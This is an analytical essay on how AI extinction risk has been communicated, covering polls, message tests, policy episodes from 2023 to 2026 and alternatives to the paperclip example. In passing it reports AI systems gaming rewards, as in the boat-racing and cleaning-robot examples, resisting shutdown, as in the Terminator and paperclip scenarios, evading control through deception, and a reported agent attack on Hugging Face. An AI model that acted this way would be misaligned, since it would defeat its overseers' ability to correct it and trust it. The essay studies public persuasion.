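With so many choices, the low rank is unlikely to be a fluke for these particular messages. But the scores only show how the messages compare with each other. Every question produces one best and one worst, so the 18 scores must average about zero, and some will be negative even if all the messages work very well. If a message about jobs would persuade 35% of people to sign a petition and one about extinction would persuade 30%, the extinction message could easily finish last, although it would be a great success by most campaigns' standards. It could also finish last if it persuaded nobody. The test can't distinguish these cases, because it didn't show anyone a petition or include a comparison group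 that saw no message.

The test also did not measure whether a message about extinction makes people trust the speaker less. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public", a stronger claim than a ranking can support. They were arguing for a change in how the field presents AI risk, and their article reads that way, though they acknowledge several of its limits.

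Three messages are also a small sample for a theme. The average for mental health was low largely because of one odd message, in which a user praised AI as a therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme would have scored about zero. A badly worded message about extinction could have lowered that theme's average in the same way.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why existential risk ranked low: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations on messages about AI. Their results count somewhat against the first, since the theme of weapons of mass destruction also involves mass death but ranked higher. Unfamiliarity fits the results better, because most people have seen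 pictures of a nuclear explosion.

They also have to explain *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film depicting a nuclear war, which they believe mobilised the public. They say it worked because nuclear weapons had actually destroyed two cities and millions of people still remembered the Second World War. If they are right, messages about AI escaping control should become more effective as real incidents accumulate. The test took place nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it would be worth repeating.

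If unfamiliarity is the problem, the paperclip maximizer looks like an especially bad choice for a campaign, because the story is so far from ordinary life, even though paperclips are familiar. But this is an inference from a theory that fits one test, and no message about paperclips appears in the descriptions of the results.

### Searches

Google searches give evidence of public interest that doesn't depend on a pollster's questions. Trippenbach and colleagues looked at worldwide searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the one-sentence statement came out, and otherwise stayed very low. The international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November made little difference.

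A smaller peak in August 2025 coincided with a much bigger rise in searches for "AI suicide", after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been near zero, rose at the same time. Coverage of his death seems to have led more people to look for information about regulation than all the warnings about extinction had.

These figures come from Google Trends, which shows search volume relative to the highest peak on the chart, so "near zero" means small compared with that peak. Someone worried about extinction might also type "will AI kill us", which would not be counted under "AI extinction". The data end a year before Jacob Coxon's resignation, which probably caused far more searches than the 2023 statement.

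### How many people worry

The public worries much more about AI causing extinction than the search data suggest, though how much depends heavily on the question. In 2023 YouGov polled 20,810 American adults on how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. More recent figures come from The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a magazine's report on its own poll, and from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

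| Poll of Americans | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned about the possibility that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

The last two rows come from different questions, so they don't show a rise from 27% to 73% in one summer. A person can think extinction unlikely and still be concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten survival. Someone with a p(doom) of 11%, the median in the AI Impacts polls, might well answer the two questions differently.

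News reports can blur such differences further. Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) on 16 September. The same day, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. The two articles appear to describe the same poll, but seeing a moderate risk is not quite the same as being afraid.

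Asking the same question repeatedly gives the best evidence of a trend. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The paperclip story can hardly explain this difference, since both groups could have heard it for years. Changes in party politics, or in who people associate with the AI industry, seem more likely causes.

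Agreement with the one-sentence statement also varies a lot between groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the audience at a talk, 93% of whom agreed beforehand, with two earlier surveys. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. This gap is weak evidence that exposure to the field's arguments and its odder stories makes people more sceptical. The students had probably come across more of them than the average voter, but they also differed in age, education and much else, and the surveys were a year apart.

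More people worry about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own, as in the paperclip maximizer scenario. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Likewise, in the AI Impacts polls, arguments about human processes raised p(doom) more than arguments about new agents did. But fear of autonomous AI is also common. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

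The exotic stories clearly haven't prevented a large part of the public from taking the danger seriously, at least when pollsters ask about it. But this doesn't show that the stories were harmless, since concern might have been higher without them.

### How high they rank it

Voters rank AI low among their concerns when they aren't prompted about it. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reports a Gallup poll, taken before the November 2026 midterm elections, in which the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes another survey, less than two months after Coxon's resignation, in which the economy and living costs ranked well above AI.

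The Argument's figures suggest that few voters who think AI will probably kill everyone make it a priority. Of all voters, 27% thought extinction likely, and 25% thought it likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who thought it likely and did rank AI in their top two, or roughly 7% of those who expect extinction. Among everyone else, about 4 out of 73 ranked AI in their top two, or 5%. Because the figures are rounded, there may be no difference between the two groups.

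Perhaps many people who tell a pollster that extinction is likely don't quite believe it. A reader of the AI Impacts results made a similar point, that the world would look quite different if the median person really expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction. Or people may believe it but think voting can't do anything about it. In either case, an advocate who replaced the paperclips with a more persuasive example might raise the 27% without raising the 6% much.

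People can also support AI safety measures while giving them low priority. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans held that view in October. People also react strongly when AI affects them locally. In a poll mentioned by EconoTimes, 72% opposed an AI data center in their own community.

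### Trust in the speaker

Critics of the exotic stories mostly fear that they make the speaker look foolish. A listener might come away from the paperclip story slightly more worried about AI but also convinced that the speaker is a crank. That would count as a success in the studies above, because they measured what people thought about AI and not what they thought of the speaker.

No published study seems to have compared how much people trust a speaker who tells the paperclip story, or describes the basilisk, with how much they trust one who states the same concern plainly. This is the main gap in the evidence on whether the stories did any damage. The polls don't measure this effect. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but those leaders are not AI safety researchers, and people have many reasons to distrust them.

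The nearest thing to such a comparison is a pilot study that Noah Wilson described on the Effective Altruism Forum. Wilson gave 100 Americans one of four short texts:

- a summary of experts' concerns
- an explanation of why AIs might take goals literally and seek resources and self-preservation
- an analogy about superintelligence
- a story in which humans gradually lose control

The second text makes roughly the same argument as the paperclip thought experiment without mentioning paperclips. It mentions genies and King Midas, describes an AI that paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing, and then presents a hypothetical AI whose goal is to design a nuclear power plant.

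This text increased concern the least, with an average score of 1.24, and the story about losing control increased it the most, at 1.88. The order was the same for support for regulation, where the two scored 1.60 and 2.04. In Wilson's own conversations with sceptical friends and relatives, though, explaining literal goals had often been effective.

The differences could easily be due to chance. With 25 readers per text, including five friends or family members of Wilson's, differences in concern this large would turn up about 18% of the time even if the four texts were equally effective. The study would have needed about 210 participants to have a good chance of detecting differences of that size. If the result held up, it would suggest that the argument is hard to get across even with a sensible example, and that a story can work well if it is believable.

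Wilson also reported that 79% of participants became more concerned about AI, compared with the 20% who raised their p(doom) in the main AI Impacts poll. Wilson's texts were longer, but the difference in how the questions were asked probably matters more. AI Impacts asked for an estimate before and after the reading, while Wilson asked people directly how the reading had changed their level of concern. Participants who had just been paid to read about a danger may have felt it was polite to say they were more concerned.

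A proper test would be easy and inexpensive. Researchers could write three versions of one explanation of instrumental convergence: one with an AI that makes paperclips, one with an AI that designs a power plant, and one with no example. Each participant would read one version, supposedly by the same researcher, and then rate how competent and trustworthy that researcher seemed. Comparing ratings for the first two versions would show the effect of the example's strangeness, and comparing the second with the third would show the effect of including an example at all.

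Suppose that these ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points. The number of people they need for each version is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 390

or just under 1,200 for all three. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 participants on Prolific, about $1.57 each. At that price the whole experiment would cost less than $2,000, which is very little compared with the time people have spent arguing about the question.

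An experiment on the basilisk needs a different design, because any harm would come through LessWrong's reputation. Half the participants could first read a short news item about LessWrong's ban on discussing the basilisk, and the other half an equally long item about a dull topic. Everyone would then read the same sober statement about AI risk from a researcher with ties to LessWrong, and rate that researcher.

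Participants on Prolific are not senators or professors, and reading a scenario once can't reproduce the effect of years of jokes about it. The researchers could at least contact participants again a week later to ask what they remembered and whether they had told anyone about it. The paperclip scenario would have its best chance of outperforming the alternatives on those two measures.

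## Policy episodes in which the framing mattered

Researchers cannot randomly assign political leaders to hear about thought experiments such as the paperclip maximizer, so the evidence on policy comes from a few episodes, each with several possible causes. But transcripts, laws and official statements record what politicians said and what they did next.

### Laughter in the briefing room

Time published Yudkowsky's call to shut down AI development on 29 March 2023. The next day Peter Doocy of Fox News raised it with Karine Jean-Pierre, President Joe Biden's press secretary (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023). Doocy first asked whether the government would regulate AI, as the signatories of the Future of Life Institute's open letter wanted, and Jean-Pierre gave a routine answer about principles from the previous October. He then quoted an expert from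 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom he did not name, as saying that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die." He asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?"

The room laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre, who told the reporter his delivery was "quite something". He asked, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" She repeated that the government had a comprehensive process in place. The transcript marks laughter from the room four times before she thanked him "for the drama" and moved on. The next reporter, who wanted to ask about an American journalist detained in Russia, apologised for raising "a little more serious topic".

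The reporters were laughing either at the extinction claim or at Doocy's deadpan question, which was itself a joke. No one mentioned paperclips or the basilisk. Doocy had also made the claim blunter than Yudkowsky's, which was that everyone's death was the most likely result of building a superhuman AI under anything like current conditions. In the same exchange, Jean-Pierre said, "We are taking this very seriously."

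The administration then acted fairly quickly. Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four AI companies on 4 May. In July seven companies promised the White House they would let outsiders test their models. On 30 October, seven months after the laughter, Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. One of the dangers it listed was a model that could evade "human control or oversight" through deception, which is close to what Yudkowsky had warned about.

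Fiction may even have added to Biden's concern about AI. The Associated Press reported that he had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, whose villain is a rogue AI, at Camp David that year. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, said that if Biden hadn't already been worried, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. Reed also said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and heard cloned voices. The film anecdote comes from an aide and is appealing enough to deserve some suspicion, but it suggests that a far-fetched story can alarm a politician.

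### One sentence and a summit

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence statement on extinction two months after the briefing. In the introduction, the Center explained that the statement was meant to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks. The statement also showed how many experts shared that concern. Hinton and Bengio were among the signatories, which made the concern harder to dismiss as crazy.

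Politicians quoted the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk, published in May 2023. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, said the day after its release that his government was looking at it very carefully. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it out in her annual speech to the European Parliament in September. Sunak quoted it in a speech on 26 October, in which he described losing control of a superintelligence as an unlikely but extreme case and said people need not lose sleep over it yet.

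Although the sentence contains no story, the critics were not much gentler than they had been about paperclips. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called the warnings a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", and the AI researcher Deborah Raji called them a "sci-fi narrative". Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, thought that debating extinction was "an absurd use of our time".

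Sunak announced on 7 June that Britain would host a summit on AI safety, only eight days after the statement came out. He had already met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May to discuss risks that included "existential threats". He also wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation, which would have been a reason to hold a summit even without the statement. The statement probably strengthened a plan that was already forming.

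The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Three of its four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", but did not use the word "extinction". In London that week, Harris argued that a faulty algorithm which cost an old man his health insurance would be existential for him. She was objecting to the summit's priorities, but she attended it and announced an American AI safety institute.

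### The advisers

While ministers prepared for Bletchley, reporters looked into who was advising them. In September 2023 Politico reported that people with links to effective altruism had helped shape Sunak's approach to AI. In October it reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was using Open Philanthropy money to pay the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In December Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, which Open Philanthropy also funded, had played an important part in drafting Biden's executive order.

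Politico's reporters wrote mainly about money and priorities. They quoted critics who thought the advisers were steering politicians' attention away from present harms and towards rules that would suit the leading companies. The advisers' belief in strange scenarios made the articles more colourful, but a network of fellows paid by one foundation would have been newsworthy whatever its members believed.

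It is hard to find anyone who lost access to government in 2023 or 2024 because of these links. Ian Hogarth, an investor, published an essay in the Financial Times in April 2023 with "God-like AI" in the title. Two months later the British government put him in charge of its new AI taskforce. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that staff at the American standards agency were in revolt over the expected appointment to its new safety institute of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher with ties to effective altruism. The Commerce Department appointed him the following month.

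The reports may have done slower damage by giving opponents something to quote. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reported for Axios that by 2026 David Sacks, an influential adviser to President Donald Trump, was speaking of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. People in that network clearly had less access under Trump than under Biden, but so did most people who had worked for Biden. To tell whether their politics or their unusual friends reduced their access, one would need a case of someone with the same politics but without those friends.

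### What happened to present harms

A study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2023 tried to check the critics' fear that extinction would crowd out everything else against what governments and foundations did. The person who wrote it disclosed that they worked in AI governance and were closer to the existential risk side than to the other.

The first of its five measures was policy. Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks, and members of Congress from both parties had introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and other present problems. The summit was slight evidence for the opposite conclusion, because of three of its four discussions. The organisers had said they thought other bodies could deal better with problems such as bias.

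The second measure was Google searches for 14 topics, organisations and people associated with present harms. A statistical model estimated how interest in each changed when interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation. For ten of the 14, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Interest in the linguist Emily Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations, and interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Interest in copyright fell by 0.3 and interest in "AI ethics" by 0.1. The model assumes that, apart from general interest in AI, nothing outside it affects both kinds of search at once. That is unlikely, and according to the study itself, the model is not accurate.

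The third measure was Twitter followers, which critics of AI companies also gained faster after the spring of 2023 than before. The fourth was grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, which both fund work on present harms. The table covers the three cases in which the study lists a 2021 grant and a 2023 grant from the same foundation to the same organisation. Each amount is divided by the length of the grant.

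| Foundation and recipient | 2021 grant, per year | 2023 grant, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, Algorithmic Justice League | $0.11 million | $0.44 million |
| Ford, Distributed AI Research Institute | $0.33 million | $0.55 million |
| MacArthur, AI for the People | $0.10 million | $0.18 million |

All three went up. However, in 2021 MacArthur had also given a two-year, $1 million grant to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, and the study lists no renewal. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have been made before the spring. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over how many years.

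The last measure, a comparison with environmentalism, was inconclusive. People who worry about climate change rarely complain that it distracts from the loss of bird habitats, but this may be because few environmentalists care about only one of the two.

The study's findings make it very unlikely that interest in present harms suddenly collapsed. They can't show whether funding and attention would have grown even faster without the extinction statement, because ChatGPT was increasing interest in every question about AI at the same time. The study also ends in 2023, before most of the relevant legislation.

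### California

The phrase "science fiction" had its most serious political effect in the fight over SB 1047, a California bill that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow safety plans and be able to shut a model down completely. The state's attorney general could have sued them if they failed to take reasonable care and a disaster followed.

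Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, told the Financial Times that the bill created "massive liabilities for science-fiction risks". LeCun called existential risk an illusion that a few "delusional" think tanks were promoting. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, wrote to Wiener that the bill was skewed towards hypothetical dangers and neglected demonstrable ones such as misinformation and deepfakes.

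Both houses of the legislature passed the bill anyway, by wide margins. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Earlier that month he had told a technology conference that he had to distinguish demonstrable from hypothetical risks and couldn't solve for everything, which sounds like Lofgren's objection. But in his veto message he objected instead that a law covering only the largest models could create a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

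Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing the bill may not have been his real ones. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi, the most powerful Democrat in the state's congressional delegation, and Newsom's veto message mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. If the charge of science fiction helped defeat the bill, it probably did so by giving people with other objections a respectable and amusing way to express them.

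Later events support the view that the strange idea of a model escaping its developer's control was not the main obstacle to SB 1047. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and one of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill. A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their plans for dealing with catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The new bill dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement and liability for disasters but kept the idea of a model escaping control.

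Neither bill mentioned extinction. The table shows how the official texts described the danger.

| Text | Description of the danger |
|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, 2023 | Models that pose serious risks to security or public health, for example by evading human control through deception |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Serious or catastrophic harm, including from problems of control |
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, for example from a cyberattack |
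| SB 53, signed in 2025 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident |

Lawyers need a threshold that a court can apply, and human extinction is of little use as one. So by the time an idea from AI safety research becomes law, someone has usually removed the scenarios that people ridiculed. A legislator could vote for SB 53, for example, without having any opinion about superintelligence.

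### Paris

Two summits later, in Paris on 11 February 2025, US Vice President J. D. Vance told the audience he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. When a large company asks for safety rules, he said, governments should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

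Vance mentioned no thought experiment and did not mock the idea of extinction. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's declaration, though for different reasons. The British government complained that the text included too little about national security. Three days after his speech, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name of the American institute in June. Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, as his party had promised before the election.

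In May 2025, Vice President Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario with two endings, in one of which AI kills nearly everyone. Asked whether the government might need to slow down, he wondered whether China would pause too, and said that if it didn't, Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese AI. He discussed the long and rather wild story politely, and his objection was to the slowdown that its writers might want.

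### The "Hoax Buster"

By September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies were among those asking for rules. Four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation put extinction in the headlines, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development. He cited the attack on Hugging Face and worried that a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself.

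Trump's first response was mild, rejecting a slowdown but saying guardrails could be added (Ingham, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits*). On Monday 14 September he was much angrier. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes him as writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that only China was happy about, and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

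In the post quoted in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), he mocked an image from film, summing up the hoax as the idea that "Robots will be marching into our Cities" to get rid of everyone. He repeated the point by phone to a conference in Los Angeles, where Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, put him on speaker. None of the people he was answering had predicted marching robots, though Coxon had mentioned the Terminator.

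Better examples would probably not have protected AI safety researchers from Trump's dismissal. He put AI warnings in the same category as climate change, the investigation into his campaign's links with Russia, and his impeachments. Climate scientists rely on long records of measurements rather than thought experiments like the paperclip maximizer, yet he calls their warnings a hoax too. Basu thought Trump had come to see the AI boom as his own achievement and calls for safety as an attempt to take it away from him.

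Vance invoked the novel *Frankenstein* on the *All-In* podcast, telling AI companies, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop" (Times of Oman, *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation*, 2026). If it was too late to stop, he wanted them to build defences and share them, and he complained that Anthropic was denying other firms the tools to protect themselves from its newest models. He accepted that Amodei was sincere, but he also called the companies' push for regulation a "Trojan horse" (Sunil, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, 2026) and told Americans they should not be scared.

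Both sides used the image of Frankenstein's monster. Hale (2026), *'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'*, is about members of Congress who wanted guardrails before the midterm elections. In 2023 Ryan Calo had used the image to criticize the companies' motives. Vance used it to argue that the companies should clean up their own mess. People seem to choose such images to fit a conclusion they have already reached, so counting hostile uses would be a poor measure of how persuasive the images are.

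Vance still wanted Congress and the White House to agree on some rules that would address the risks and keep the country ahead of China, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026). By 2 October he was comparing the excitement about AI, and the attempts to regulate it, with the official response to COVID-19, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reports in *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026).

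### From ridicule to a task force

About two weeks after the "hoax" posts, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and announced a voluntary accord. It would include internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

On 4 October Trump created a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They were to consult AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, among others. Trump wanted the group to make sure America kept its lead and to protect the interests of all Americans. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence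 Force* (2026) pointed out that he had not said what powers the group would have.

Trump used the name "Super Intelligence Force" because he had been trying to rebrand AI as "super intelligence", which he evidently thought sounded impressive. Bostrom had used the word "superintelligence" in 2003 for a machine that might turn the Earth into paperclip factories.

In early November Trump told CBS's *60 Minutes* that AI's dangers were manageable (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). According to a summary on the Chinese news site ifeng, he said he didn't mind guardrails and would work on them with Democrats, as long as the US did not become a distant second to China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

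These remarks conflict less than they seem to. On 13 September, before the angriest posts, he had offered roughly the same position of light guardrails, no slowdown and no strong regulation. The main change was that he now called the danger manageable instead of a hoax. This was a small gain for people who wanted binding rules, and he could reverse it in his next post.

### Comparing the causes

The same officials sometimes acted differently over time, which helps in comparing the possible causes. Biden's staff joked about extinction in March 2023, then addressed loss of control in an order that October. Newsom vetoed one bill on catastrophic risk and signed another. Trump went from "hoax" to "manageable" in eight weeks. The paperclip story and the basilisk can't explain these changes because they were equally well known before and after each one, though they could still have weakened every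 decision.

Industry lobbying explains a good deal about SB 1047. Large companies fought that bill, which included liability, while SB 53 met much less resistance and had Anthropic's support. Lobbying explains less about September 2026, when several of the most powerful people in the industry asked for oversight and the president told them they were bad at business. But Huang opposed them, as did investors, whose shares slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay.

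Famous scientists made the extinction claim respectable enough for Sunak and von der Leyen to repeat. Hinton and Bengio, two of those scientists, then supported SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it. Their support seems to have influenced what politicians talked about more than whom they made liable.

Party politics had the most influence on which policies lasted. Biden's order survived for less than 15 months, and no change to its wording would have saved it. Elections can also push politicians toward caution about AI. Franzen cites a September 2026 poll by the Democratic-aligned firm Blue Rose Research, in which 64% of respondents thought it likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. A technology policy group has accused the firm of asking leading questions about AI, so the figure may be too high. But the Associated Press was already describing AI as a political liability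 for Trump, who had an obvious reason to sound more careful with midterm elections approaching.

Competition with China is the objection that better communication would do least to remove. Vance raised it after reading *AI 2027*, and Trump raised it both when he called the danger a hoax and when he called it manageable. Someone can accept every step of the paperclip argument and still think it would be worse for China to build such an AI first. To answer that, advocates would need a plan for an agreement that both countries could verify, whatever examples they used.

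People asking for rules in 2026 could cite real incidents, which Yudkowsky could not do in 2023. When Amodei argued that AI agents could act together against their makers' wishes, he could point to an attack from that July. The president still called it all a hoax two days later, but the accord and the task force followed within about three weeks. The attack, Coxon's resignation, the polls and the companies' own requests all came within a few months of each other, and the public record does not show which of them persuaded the president.

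## What communicators changed and why

People who explain AI risk for a living have had to choose their examples without good experiments to guide them. Their strategy papers, essays and fundraising appeals show what they tried and what they hoped for. These documents are much weaker evidence about what worked, because people whose careers depend on a message are rarely the best judges of whether it works.

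### A budget for weirdness

A few months after *Superintelligence* came out, Wildeford (2014), in *You have a set amount of "Weirdness Points". Spend them wisely*, advised effective altruists to voice only a few strange opinions, because each one makes their other opinions seem strange. Someone who asks friends to give half their income to MIRI, become vegan, arrange to have their bodies frozen at death and campaign for open borders will meet a lot of resistance, but might do better with just one of those causes. Wildeford also suggested that effective altruists leave AI to MIRI and not talk about it much at 80,000 Hours. Instead, AI became the careers group's main subject.

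Wildeford admitted that the evidence for the idea was not very strong. Social psychologists have a similar concept, "idiosyncrasy credits", which group members earn by first conforming and being useful, and which make others more tolerant of their odd behaviour. But newspaper readers who see a story about paperclips don't know the researchers, so they have no past good behaviour to weigh against it. Readers of the post also objected that audiences disagree about what is weird, and that some people like weirdness. Another effective altruist thought a researcher could safely express more weird ideas if respectable allies made up for the lost credibility, as Bostrom and the astronomer Martin Rees had arguably done for Yudkowsky.

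Suppose audiences tolerate only a limited number of strange claims from a speaker. A speaker who can explain instrumental convergence equally well with a duller example should then drop the paperclip story, because it lowers credibility without improving the explanation. But the speaker should still make the extinction claim, since the purpose of leaving out other strange claims is to make audiences more willing to consider that one.

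### The cleaning robot

In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and other researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote that people could discuss AI accidents productively without extreme scenarios about superintelligence, and that such scenarios tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used an office-cleaning robot as its main example. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision. While trying out new ways to mop, it might put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Each mishap illustrated a general problem that machine learning researchers could study on existing systems.

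Other researchers have cited the paper thousands of times, and Vael Gates's interviewees preferred technical writing of this sort to philosophy. So the change probably helped the field's reputation among engineers, though it is hard to say how much. Deep learning was improving quickly in the same years and would have drawn people to safety problems anyway. The example works less well with other audiences, because a legislator who hears about a broken vase may reasonably wonder why anybody wants an international treaty.

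### Kings, crows and killer robots

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell used King Midas as an example for general readers. His proposed remedy was to build machines that remain uncertain about what people want, and so have a reason to let people correct them, rather than to word the wish better. The myth does not suggest this remedy by itself. It also has an escape that the paperclip story lacks, since in Ovid's version Midas repents and a god lets him wash the gift away in a river. The editors who ran Walsh's Midas extract in December 2026 added some of what the myth leaves out with a headline about AI that "will do anything to pursue its goal".

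In *Alternative Thought Experiments for AI Safety*, McDonald worried about a different misunderstanding, that listeners who assume intelligence brings morality would hear the paperclip story as one about a machine "turning evil". He substituted a real case in which staff at a French theme park taught six rooks to drop litter into a box that gave them a treat, and the birds sometimes dropped in bits of wood instead. McDonald's explanation was that a crow doesn't know what counts as litter. But the trainer thought the birds were trying to trick him, which would make the example better, because Bostrom's AI also knows what its makers meant and pursues the reward anyway.

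Matthew Yglesias took the opposite approach in his newsletter Slow Boring and defended analogies with the *Terminator* films, which most people already know. The films contain more of the argument than researchers usually admit. In the second one, the military computer Skynet attacks after its operators panic and try to unplug it, so its motive for self-preservation is much like a paperclip maximizer's. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that such films help people imagine a loss of control, but think they leave audiences picturing superhero villains. The paperclip story did persuade some people, though the evidence here is a single comment from one of Yglesias's readers, who wrote that the "real revelation" had been the thought experiment and the game.

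Peter Salib and his co-author at AI Frontiers changed the argument as well as the illustration. They dropped the assumption that an AI's goals would be arbitrary, and cited the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who found only "grains of truth" in instrumental convergence. They argue instead that humans rob and fight each other over scarce resources, so even humanlike AIs might compete with people in the same way. As a first step toward making cooperation more rewarding for both sides, they would give sufficiently capable AIs the right to make contracts, own property and bring some kinds of lawsuit, a proposal some newcomers would find stranger than the paperclip scenario.

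| Example | What it keeps of the paperclip story | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning robot | A machine earns its reward in a way nobody wanted | Any reason to fear for one's life |
| King Midas | Disaster without malice | An agent that plans, seeks resources and resists correction |
| Litter-collecting crows | Cleverness without human values | Any large danger |
| The Terminator | A machine that fights back when people try to turn it off | The point that it need not hate anyone |
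| Humanlike AIs in competition with people | Conflict over resources | Alien goals, and a single memorable image |

Communicators have chosen between these examples mainly by judgement. Noah Wilson's small pilot study doesn't help them choose much better, because the text that mentioned Midas contained several other examples.

### From imagined cases to incidents

A speaker who can point to something that happened doesn't need a thought experiment. An early example came from OpenAI in December 2016, when researchers trained an AI to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. Instead of finishing the race, it circled endlessly in a lagoon, hitting the same targets and catching fire, and scored about 20% more than human players. The example was real and easy to film, but it wasn't frightening.

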